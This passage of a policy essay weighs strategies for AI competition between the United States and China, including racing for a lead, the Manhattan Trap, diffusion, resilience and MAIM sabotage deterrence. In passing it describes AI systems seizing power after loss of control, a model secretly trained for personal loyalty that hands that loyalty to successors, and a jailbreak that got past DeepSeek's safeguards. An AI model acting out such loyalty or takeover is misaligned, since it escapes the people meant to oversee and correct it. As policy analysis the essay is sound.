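The June essay also explains why Amodei thinks the stakes are so high. He imagines AI as a country of 100 million geniuses, with ten million working on military strategy, ten million on drone manufacture, ten million on weapons research and so on. A nation three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing American Marines from the Second World War.

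In *The Race to What*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, finds this kind of argument incomplete. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why energy, factories, minerals and alliances seem to matter so little in the argument. The objection is fair, since even ten million AI geniuses designing drones would need someone to build them. Anthropic concedes part of the point in *2028*, which says that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster across its economy and security services.

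### A lead as time for safety

A lead could be useful even if no country can dominate another. Aschenbrenner expects that developers will need to slow down at critical moments during an intelligence explosion, perhaps by six months, to make sure they can control what they are building. They might also move much of their computing power from improving the AI to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. He thinks a country two years ahead could take these steps, but a country two months ahead would be too frightened to.

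Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a country has a lead of L months. It works at a fraction s of its normal speed for T months, while its rival keeps moving at the leader's normal speed. The leader then loses (1 − s)T months of its lead, so it stays ahead only if

(1 − s)T < L

A complete stop of six months would cut a 24-month lead to 18 months and turn a two-month lead into a four-month deficit. At half speed, a country would lose a two-month lead in four months and a 24-month lead in four years.

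The rival might not keep a steady pace, though. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, they would slow down when American companies did, and the lead would last longer. Anthropic says they do depend on copying, through distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. China's Commerce Ministry rejects the American accusations as groundless, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But a rival could also speed up during the pause by starting its own intelligence explosion, which makes Aschenbrenner's plan harder to follow. Few governments would be willing to pause for six months if a few months could decide who dominates the world.

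In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It thought that closing loopholes in the chip controls and stopping distillation might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic supports a "near-term lead" but warns that the word "race" gives the false impression of a finish line. It argues that a close contest would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate.

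Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. It cites an American government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that the Chinese model was easier to misuse, but not much evidence about which country is more likely to lose control of a superintelligence, because a model can refuse to help criminals and still act against its developer's intentions.

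Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser for AI under President Biden, also thinks that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to prioritise safety, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. Buchanan and Collins (2026) argue in *The Bitter Struggle* that democracies must not lose the contest over AI, but that how they win it may matter most of all.

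By September 2026, Amodei wanted both an American lead and slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on alignment. KPBS reported that he also warned in the essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that Amodei acknowledged that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

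Amodei also urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. This is hard to reconcile with using the lead for safety, because each month of slowing down shrinks a country's lead. A government that always wants the largest possible lead will never be ready to slow down. To follow the plan, it would have to decide in advance how large a lead is enough and what would make it slow down.

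### A lead as a way to get an agreement

Advocates also think a lead would help the United States negotiate with China. Anthropic says talks on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty between close rivals "fanciful" because either side could gain too much by cheating.

He compares an AI treaty with two kinds of nuclear agreement. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated large cuts, but each kept thousands of weapons. A country that secretly built a few more would have gained little. If both had disarmed completely, a small secret programme could have given one of them an overwhelming advantage. He thinks an AI treaty would be like complete disarmament if a few months of secret progress could be decisive. If AI improves slowly enough for the other side to notice cheating and respond,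 a treaty between equals looks much more realistic.

Aschenbrenner says that a strong lead produced the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb, and it backed the arrangement with its military power. But this history is a poor fit for his plan for China, because American strength helped to restrain weaker countries without getting the main rival to give up the technology. When the United States had a nuclear monopoly in 1946, it couldn't persuade the Soviet Union to accept controls. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when both superpowers had huge arsenals and wanted to keep the bomb from others. China had tested its own bomb in 1964 and didn't join the treaty until 1992.

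### Which arguments need permanence

The arguments for a lead share some premises, but they part ways over how long it has to last.

| Purpose of the lead | What has to be true | How long it has to last |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Superintelligence is militarily decisive. An authoritarian winner could entrench its rule for good. The United States can win without causing a disaster. | Until no authoritarian rival could ever catch up |
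| Coalition | Democracies can control the supply chain and stay united. Holdouts would rather join than fight. | Long enough to attract members, then indefinitely for an "eternal 1991" |
| Safety and bargaining | The leader is far enough ahead and willing to slow down. Extra time makes AI safer or an agreement more likely. | Until the safety work is done or an agreement can hold without the lead |

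Only dominance and the coalition's final goal need a permanent advantage. A government that wants time for safety work can let its rival catch up once that work is done. But if every new model brought new dangers, the government would keep needing more time and could gradually come to seek a permanent lead.

A state that seeks a lead to gain bargaining power can also end up needing a lasting one. If China kept an agreement only because the United States was stronger, the United States would have to stay stronger for as long as it wanted the agreement to last. An agreement that both countries could verify, and that both preferred to racing, could outlast the lead. Anyone who wants a lead for bargaining therefore has to say which kind of agreement they have in mind.

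### The danger of concentrated power at home

Aschenbrenner's fear of a dictator with obedient machines applies to democracies too. An elected president who controlled the only superintelligence would have no foreign rival to fear, and might no longer need soldiers and officials at home to cooperate. Aschenbrenner recognises that anyone with this power would face a "terrible temptation" to use it against their opponents. He hopes Americans could rely on the wisdom of the people who wrote their constitution.

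*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a takeover might happen. Leaders have traditionally needed many people to help them seize power, and those people could refuse, but AI could do their work instead. A head of state might order the military to use systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company might secretly train a model to serve them, and that model might pass the loyalty on to its successors. Or a small group might have sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at strategy and hacking. A single, secret national project would make this last danger worse, because few people outside it would know what its systems could do.

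Amodei takes this objection seriously and proposes several safeguards. Autonomous weapons should be subject to courts, laws and senior human overseers, perhaps through an off switch controlled by judges or a legal panel. Governments should be barred from using fully autonomous weapons against their own people. Anyone facing legal action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the system officials use in the case. He also wants to stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data from private companies and using AI to analyse it in bulk.

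He doesn't think companies can safely be trusted with all this power either. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold it to its mission, and he wants the industry to look for stronger checks. Such a trust might restrain a company's executives, but it would help little if a government took control of the company's models.

A lead could be worth some added risk at home if it greatly reduced the danger from abroad. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a lead cuts the chance of foreign authoritarian dominance from 10% to 4% but raises the chance of a takeover at home from 1% to 5%. The total risk falls from 11% to 9%, so the lead helps. If the chance of a takeover at home rises to 8% instead, the total becomes 12% and the lead makes things worse. The case for a lead therefore depends on good safeguards at home as well as on the threat from China.

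Several of Amodei's safeguards would be hard to enforce in a secret programme. A judge can't switch off a weapon she doesn't know exists, and defendants can't demand AI as good as the government's if its best model is classified. Congress would probably have to pass these rules before the government had such systems, while officials and companies still needed Congress's cooperation. Amodei warns that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could change completely in that time.

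## The case against seeking dominance

Some critics of a race for dominance accept that superintelligence could give its owner power over everyone else, but argue that racing to build it would be self-destructive. Others argue that a country can stay safe without dominating anyone. The first argument mainly supports seeking an agreement, which requires the rival's cooperation, while the second supports better defences and wider use of AI, which a country can start on at once, whatever the rival does.

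### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman start from what supporters of the race already believe and try to show that these beliefs count against it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons.
2. States act rationally, care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do.
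3. A rival will therefore see the project as a threat to its survival, which makes a great-power war more likely.
4. Losing control of a system that can defeat any army would be catastrophic, and the speed needed to gain such an advantage makes this more likely.
5. Whoever controls the system could dominate their fellow citizens as well as foreigners, which threatens liberal democracy.
6. Both states would therefore prefer that neither of them build it.

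Supporters need the first two beliefs to justify racing, so they can't easily drop them to avoid the conclusion.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race for superintelligence without serious danger of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might hide the project, but electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off from attacking because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that neither country could spare any time for safety.

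A rival's unawareness seems to remove the reason to race only for a government that just wants protection from that rival's project. A government that expected China to take superintelligence seriously within a few years, or that wanted dominance for its own sake, might race precisely because China hadn't yet done so. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. They also find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, though they think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The danger of war might therefore stay low for years and then rise within months.

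Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a faster race could make the world more stable, because the danger comes largely from the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows who is ahead and governments can easily miscalculate. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that rapid development is already leading companies to cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or war. Kreps's argument is strongest if AGI brings a new balance of power that everyone can see. But if AGI gives one state a decisive advantage, a shorter wait only leaves rivals less time to decide whether to fight.

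Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that the danger is greater if the system is decisive. If people lost control of such a system, it would do more damage because no army could stop it. It would also be harder to control in the first place. To be decisive, it would have to beat rival AI systems as well as armies, so it would probably have pulled ahead very quickly. Safety methods that worked on weaker systems might then fail, and developers would have little time to find new ones.

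They argue that a race would threaten democracy even without a coup, because honest leaders would also have to build the system quickly and in secret, leaving the public no say in what it could do or whom it obeyed. A superintelligence compatible with democracy would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Working out how to do this takes political philosophy as well as engineering, and a race leaves little time for either.

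To win, a state has to survive all three dangers and beat its rival. If the dangers were independent and it had a hypothetical 80% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving all three would be only 51%.

Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence, but to leave most other AI alone. Inspecting ordinary AI would expose too many secrets. No economy depends on superintelligence yet, and a project to build it should be easier to spot because it would need the very largest data centres. But companies also train their best commercial models in huge data centres, so inspectors may find it hard to tell an ordinary new model from a step towards superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman concede that this would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. They think both countries would keep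 such an agreement if each trusted the other, though a mathematical model from RAND suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development.

### What the winner would get

Supporters of racing may also overestimate what winning would bring. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define a state as racing when its main aim in AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. They list four beliefs behind this policy: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive advantage, that the nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. They accept all four for the sake of argument when they discuss the dangers of racing, but later question whether AGI would be decisive and whether others are bound to race.

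Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that leading in AI would bring dominance, because the lead might be too small. If AI improves through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. Reaching each level first would then bring little unless the leader also got far ahead, and a rival could close the gap by stealing the leader's model. In 2025, the two researchers rated AI companies' computer security at two or three on a five-point scale, where a five means a company can hold off the best-resourced states.

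An intelligence explosion could still quickly produce a gap of fifteen levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that very fast progress also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state has the advantage. This risk lowers the chance of winning but doesn't rule it out, so a government with great confidence in its engineers would probably keep seeking dominance.

The winner would also face dangers that obedient AI doesn't remove. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five routes to a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. AI with the wrong goals might seize power. People who control AGI might use it to dominate the world. Rivals might start a war to stop others from getting AGI. Rapid change might cause one disruption after another until society could no longer recover. Finally, competition might lead people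 to hand more and more decisions to AI until they lost control of their institutions, even though each system did what its users asked.

Alignment research deals directly only with the first of these. The others need laws, international agreements and stronger institutions, which all take time and public debate. A race leaves less time, and its secrecy makes debate harder.

Supporters of racing answer that slowing down gains little, because alignment researchers need powerful models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better models help, but point out that speed leaves less time to learn from each one. If a race doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, and they know less when a more dangerous one arrives. Safety tests also lose much of their value if the developer won't stop when a test reveals a problem.

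Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race no matter what. They consider that case unrealistic, because one country's race gives the other a reason to start. They recommend cooperation, from shared safety tests to an agreement not to build AGI until it is safe, with inspections and perhaps severe economic sanctions for countries that cheat. But they leave open how likely governments are to agree, and a country that can't get an agreement is close to facing a rival that will race no matter what.

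Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, group the dangers of racing into three: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI. People who want the United States to race give surprisingly little attention to the possibility of losing. American talk of a race could push China into a contest it would otherwise have avoided, and the United States could then fall behind.

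They also question Aschenbrenner's hope that the leader would use part of its lead to work on safety. In their view, the Trump administration has pursued AI dominance while showing little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. A lead gives a government time for safety work, but the government has to want to use it that way.

One of their proposals, which needs no treaty, is for the United States to share its safety research, since no country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety methods may be harder to share safely, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better weapon. The government would therefore have to choose carefully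 what to publish.

### Whether a government would take the risk anyway

A government could accept all these warnings and still race if it thought losing would be worse. Katzke and Futerman concede this with the earlier example of a government that builds superintelligence because it fears a 20% chance of a Chinese one more than a 10% chance of losing control of its own.

But their example is of a country about to succeed, and it leaves out most of the dangers they describe elsewhere. A government that is still years away might add a 5% chance of war, a 5% chance of a takeover at home and a 10% chance that China wins the race anyway. If only one of these disasters can happen, and all are equally bad, racing carries a 30% risk, compared with 20% for holding back. If holding back gave China a 40% chance, racing would look better again. These figures are also invented, but they show that the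 two sides most need to settle how much one country's restraint helps the other to win.

There is some reason to think officials would take the gamble. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants worked through an AGI crisis. Their willingness to risk stability depended on how large an advantage they expected the first country to gain. People in an exercise don't have to live with the consequences, so the exercise is only modest evidence of what a real government would do.

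Ordinary citizens might choose differently from their governments. A government that loses a war may cease to exist, but most of its people usually survive. The Allies destroyed the German and Japanese regimes in 1945, and within a few decades most people in West Germany and Japan were free and prosperous. Nobody would be left to recover from extinction. Katzke and Futerman cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

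The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that a state can't survive without people, so a government that puts national survival first should also want to prevent human extinction. Katzke and Futerman agree that extinction would destroy the state, but reply that a government may still accept some risk of it to avoid a defeat it considers more likely. They don't adopt Compton's position, and their case for cooperation doesn't depend on it, because they think both governments would prefer that neither build superintelligence.

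Security agencies exist to protect the state, so if they were in charge of AI, they might give more weight to defeat and less to extinction than most citizens would want. But more citizens might agree with their government that the risk of extinction was worth taking if superintelligence let a dictator rule forever. Compton, by contrast, could expect Nazi rule to end one day.

### Spreading technology and practising restraint

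One argument that dominance is unnecessary is that a country gains more power by spreading a broadly useful technology through its economy than by inventing it first. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding defended this claim in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced new industries, but the United States became the leading economy, largely because it spread machine tools and standardised parts across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in important areas of electronics, but the United States gained more from computers, partly because it had many more people trained to use them.

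Ding recommends that governments train large numbers of ordinary engineers and help new methods spread beyond the leading companies. He thinks a country could gain more from AGI than a rival even if the rival invented it first.

He and Allan Dafoe apply similar reasoning to war in a 2023 paper. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the paper as arguing that a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance, because military strength would still depend mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, suggests that the decisive advantage may go to the country that puts AI into its forces fastest, even if another country trains the most capable model.

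Superintelligence could break this pattern. In Ding's cases, technology spread slowly partly because people had to learn new skills and reorganise their work. An AI that could do engineers' jobs might do much of this itself, so the country that invented it could also be the first to adopt it widely. Factories and power lines would still take time to build, but perhaps not long enough for other countries to catch up.

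In *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen base a broader foreign policy on the economic importance of AI. They argue for restraint, meaning fewer military commitments abroad and more reliance on trade and diplomacy. They think nuclear weapons already protect the United States from conquest, so Chinese progress in AI does not threaten its existence. In their view, the United States should still try to lead in AI, but it can live with several centres of AI power.

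The government would invest in data, computing power and energy at home, and loosen regulation so that companies could grow. Lonergan and Jensen also suggest that it could replace some soldiers with drones and reduce defence spending. It would use partnerships to secure the chips and minerals it can't produce, and would restrict trade less than Amodei and Anthropic want. A country that restricts trade with China has to expect China to do the same. China controls 98% of the world's gallium supply and processes 90% of its rare earth minerals, and it has already imposed and then withdrawn export controls on critical minerals during a trade dispute.

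Restraint in foreign policy is very different from restraint in developing AI. Under this plan, American companies might build more powerful systems even faster, with fewer rules. Chinese officials could find it hard to tell such a policy from a race. The plan also does nothing specific to prevent loss of control. It avoids threatening China's survival, so it addresses the danger of war more than the danger from AI itself.

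### Surviving the accidents and riding out the transition

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries compete in five AI races at once. Four are contests for advantage: to develop AGI, use AI throughout their economies, dominate the global AI industry and apply AI to military power. In the fifth, they have to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. A government that focuses only on developing AGI could win that race but do badly in the others.

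Jackson expects frequent AI accidents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, closely connected systems because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Jackson therefore argues that a country should try to maximise the net benefit of AI, meaning its benefits minus the damage from accidents.

In Jackson's illustration, a country that gets advanced AI later but suffers 5% lower costs from accidents eventually overtakes the leader. How long this takes depends on how large the costs are. Let B be the yearly benefit of AI, C the leader's yearly cost and h the length of its head start in years. The runner-up's total net benefit catches up after t years, when

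(B − 0.95C)(t − h) = (B − C)t

which gives t = h(B − 0.95C)/(0.05C). With a head start of three years, the results are:

| Leader's costs as a share of its benefits | Years until the runner-up catches up |
|---|---|
| 20% | 243 |
| 50% | 63 |
| 80% | 18 |
| 90% | About 10 |

Jackson's result is therefore striking only if accidents offset most of the gains from AI. If they cost slightly more than AI brings in, the leader loses money every year while the runner-up can still make a small profit. If they cost only a fifth of the gains, a 5% saving hardly matters. The calculation also assumes that the leader never copies the runner-up's precautions.

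Many of these precautions are simple. Companies can limit how many actions an AI agent takes in an hour, restrict its access to important systems and keep a way to switch it off. They can plan for AI failures as they do for power cuts. Jackson also suggests a public channel for reporting AI misbehaviour, based on the American "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism. Companies might not do enough by themselves, because a careless business partner can still expose them to harm. Governments could help by coordinating them or setting rules.

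Jackson is mostly concerned with accidents and misuse, but a country also needs protection against a hostile state with better AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to get through the transition to AGI safely, whoever is ahead. In nuclear planning, "riding out" an attack means absorbing the first blow and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry and the systems around it harder to disrupt, and they want the military to develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI weapons as they appear. A rival would then have less to gain from attacking.

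The rideout strategy aims to make a country harder to attack, without trying to win the race or slow AI down. It could be easier to adopt than a treaty because it doesn't require China to do anything or American companies to stop. A government that adopted it could still negotiate, slow down or compete more fiercely later, as it learned more. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in the newsletter of RAND's initiative on the geopolitics of AGI, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the great powers, as an alternative to threats of war.

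A short lead could help with these defences. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, describes the first-mover advantage in hacking as "significant but perishable". A country with a better model could use it to find and repair flaws in its own software before its rivals get a similar model. The repairs would still be useful after the lead ended. This gives a government a reason to seek an early lead, but much less reason to spend heavily on keeping it forever.

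### If a rival's advantage really is decisive

Resilience might fail completely against a rival with overwhelming power. Jackson's runner-up can overtake the leader only if the leader lets it keep competing. Germany couldn't use its lead in chemicals to stop Americans from building factories, but a state with superintelligence might be able to shut down a competitor's data centres or take over its government. Lonergan and Jensen accept that a gap in AI would matter if it were large enough to undermine American security. If China could disable American nuclear forces before they responded, efficient factories and carefully managed AI agents wouldn't protect the United States.

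Supporters of resilience can answthat a country's defences partly determine whether a rival's advantage is decisive. If a fifteen-level lead were enough to defeat a country with today's defences, repairing its software and hiding its missiles better might raise the requirement to twenty. The rival would then have to stay ahead for longer, leaving more time for theft or its own mistakes to erase its lead. Better defences would also give a frightened government more time to find out whether a reported breakthrough was real. They can't guarantee safety, but the country might also lose a race for dominance.

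The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely a sudden, overwhelming advantage is. Someone who thinks it very unlikely has good reason to prefer resilience, which helps in nearly every other case and threatens nobody's survival. Stronger defences won't be enough for someone who thinks it likely. If they also believe that racing is self-destructive and that China won't keep a treaty, they may look for a way to stop any country from gaining such an advantage.

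## The case for deterring any bid by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for stopping any country from using AI to dominate the rest. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that governments that understand this will hold back. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which whoever attacks first can expect to be destroyed in return.

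All three want governments to treat AI as a national security matter, much like nuclear weapons, but oppose any attempt at a monopoly. In the earlier formula for when a bid is worth making, sabotage lowers the chance of success, p, and raises the cost of trying, K. If these effects are large enough, a government could care a great deal about AI and still have no reason to seek a permanent advantage.

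### Why a rival would interfere

A rival has reason to fear a superintelligence project whether it succeeds or fails. If the United States built a superintelligence and kept control of it, China's survival would depend on American goodwill. If the United States lost control, the AI could threaten China as much as the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion and which could set off an intelligence explosion. Even if AI research sped up just tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think that with today's safeguards, a recursion at full speed would probably end in loss of control.

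Promises can't remove the fear of a failed bid. Even if China came to believe an American pledge of restraint, and the pledge was sincere, it wouldn't protect China from an AI that ignored its makers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, adds that even America's allies would have good reason to worry.

In their April 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a successful bid would bring world domination. They estimated that China was then only about six months behind the United States and thought it could very likely steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could make that gap enormous. If the gap stayed small throughout, though, neither country would have much reason to sabotage the other.

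### The range of responses and the rules to contain them

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage to slow a project down. Next come open cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centres or supporting power plants, though they think strikes are probably unnecessary. At the top, a state could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

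They believe MAIM already describes the situation between the leading powers, because AI projects are so easy to sabotage. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still reach it, and a rival could act during the long construction.

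To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to do several things:

- Make clear which projects they would sabotage and what each step on the ladder means, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.
- Put large data centres far from cities.
- Agree not to fortify them, as the two superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.
- Let rivals inspect enough to tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI services. An AI inspector might one day report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets.
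- Keep large stocks of AI chips away from rogue regimes and extremists, whom threats of sabotage might not deter.

Countries might eventually share switches that let them turn off dangerous projects together. The standoff is meant to give countries time to make such arrangements, not to last for decades.

The strangest part of the plan is that it leaves data centres exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect their models from terrorists and criminals, but it is hard to keep a site open to one country's hackers and closed to everyone else's. Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy instead calls for extra protection, which under MAIM could look like preparation for a bid.

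### A trigger that both sides can see

Deterrence needs a trigger, often called a red line, so that the other side knows what it must not do. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI has no equivalent, and that a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find it harder to watch each other's progress than the plan assumes.

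David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, developed this objection furthest. His *Refining MAIM* (2025) says that a good red line must be one that a state has to cross to reach the forbidden goal, and that rivals can monitor and explain clearly. Hendrycks suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks that is about as late as anyone could react, and that the process might move too fast to stop. Automated research also has no clear beginning, because AI already helps human researchers and will probably take over more of their work gradually. A company that makes a model better at programming for ordinary customers could unintentionally make it better at AI research too.

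He also argues that the plan is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they can't make a precise threat until inspections show them what the rival is doing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

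The power grid example answers only part of the objection. Everyone would notice if the grid went down, so the uncertainty is about how the United States would respond. With AI, a rival may not know whether the forbidden act has happened, so it could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Abecassis would draw the red line earlier, at activities such as manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating computing power in data centres. This resembles a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of the institute, who wanted an international ban on frontier AI development and said participating countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. An earlier red line would be much easier to monitor, but states would have to give up or delay many of the benefits of advanced AI, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope to keep most of them.

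### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

A state can deter a rival by convincing it that its effort will fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. It can also threaten to make the rival regret the effort even if it succeeds, which they call deterrence by punishment. MAIM relies mainly on denial, so its effectiveness depends largely on how well sabotage works.

Abecassis expects sabotage to cause delays. Developers monitor models closely during training and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued to build AI, but more slowly. He admits this is a small sample. People who design and play such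 games may also share his assumptions about what sabotage can do.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a simpler objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published soon after the proposal. A state loses its AI programme if it gives in to the threat, or if it ignores the threat and the attack succeeds, so it may as well keep going and hope that the attack fails.

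An example with invented numbers shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a project costs 5 and has a 20% chance of winning an advantage worth 100. Without sabotage, its expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15. If sabotage has a 30% chance of stopping it, the expected value is still 0.7 × 20 − 5 = 9, so the government goes ahead. Sabotage would have to work more than 75% of the time for abandoning the project to be the better choice. If the project also produced useful commercial AI, that threshold would be higher.

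Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, might push developers toward safer ones. The state would have to divert money from research to protection. And if it kept fortifying its data centres and refusing to talk, everyone would know what it was trying to do. These benefits are real, but most of them come from slowing a bid down, which helps only if governments use the time well.

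Wildeford and Delaney note that developers might also make sabotage harder by spreading training over many sites or hiding it. But in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney points out that computing power is still very concentrated and that protecting it would take a lot of time and money. He adds that China could damage American confidence in a model just by claiming to have tampered with it, since generals would hesitate to rely on a system that might obey Beijing.

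### Whether a state would carry out the threat

A threat of sabotage deters only if the other side believes it, and the United States might be able to frighten China out of sabotaging its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 American nuclear posture review as allowing a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation, strengthening its data centres and concealing its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but they aren't sure it is riskier than MAIM without agreed rules.

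Current norms also make an attack hard to justify, because countries regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja quote this description and reject it, arguing that the state trying to dominate everyone is the aggressor and its rivals are defending themselves. They expect norms to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is possible, but norms would have to change before the crisis, and both governments would have to accept the change.

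Wildeford and Delaney also object that it can be hard to tell who carried out an attack, and a threat of retaliation can't work without knowing that. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because it means acting before a project succeeds. They are right that a secret attack can still do damage. An attacker who stays hidden also runs less risk of a response, which makes covert sabotage a more credible threat than a missile strike. But a secret attack is a poor warning. A company that blames its failed training run on faulty equipment won't learn that it has crossed a line, and its government won't learn that worse may follow.

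### Keeping an attack from becoming a war

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that escalating gradually would give each side a chance to back down. Small attacks would also show that a country was serious. This matters particularly for China because, as Delaney notes, it has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

Abecassis argues that if sabotage only delays a project, a state will have to threaten wider punishment to make the other side stop, which is much more likely to start a war. Data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so an attack meant to slow one AI project could look like an attack on the whole country.

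Rehman and colleagues fear that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but say it comes from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM, as critics claim. Without agreed rules, they argue, frightened governments would attack less predictably. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even go straight to war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

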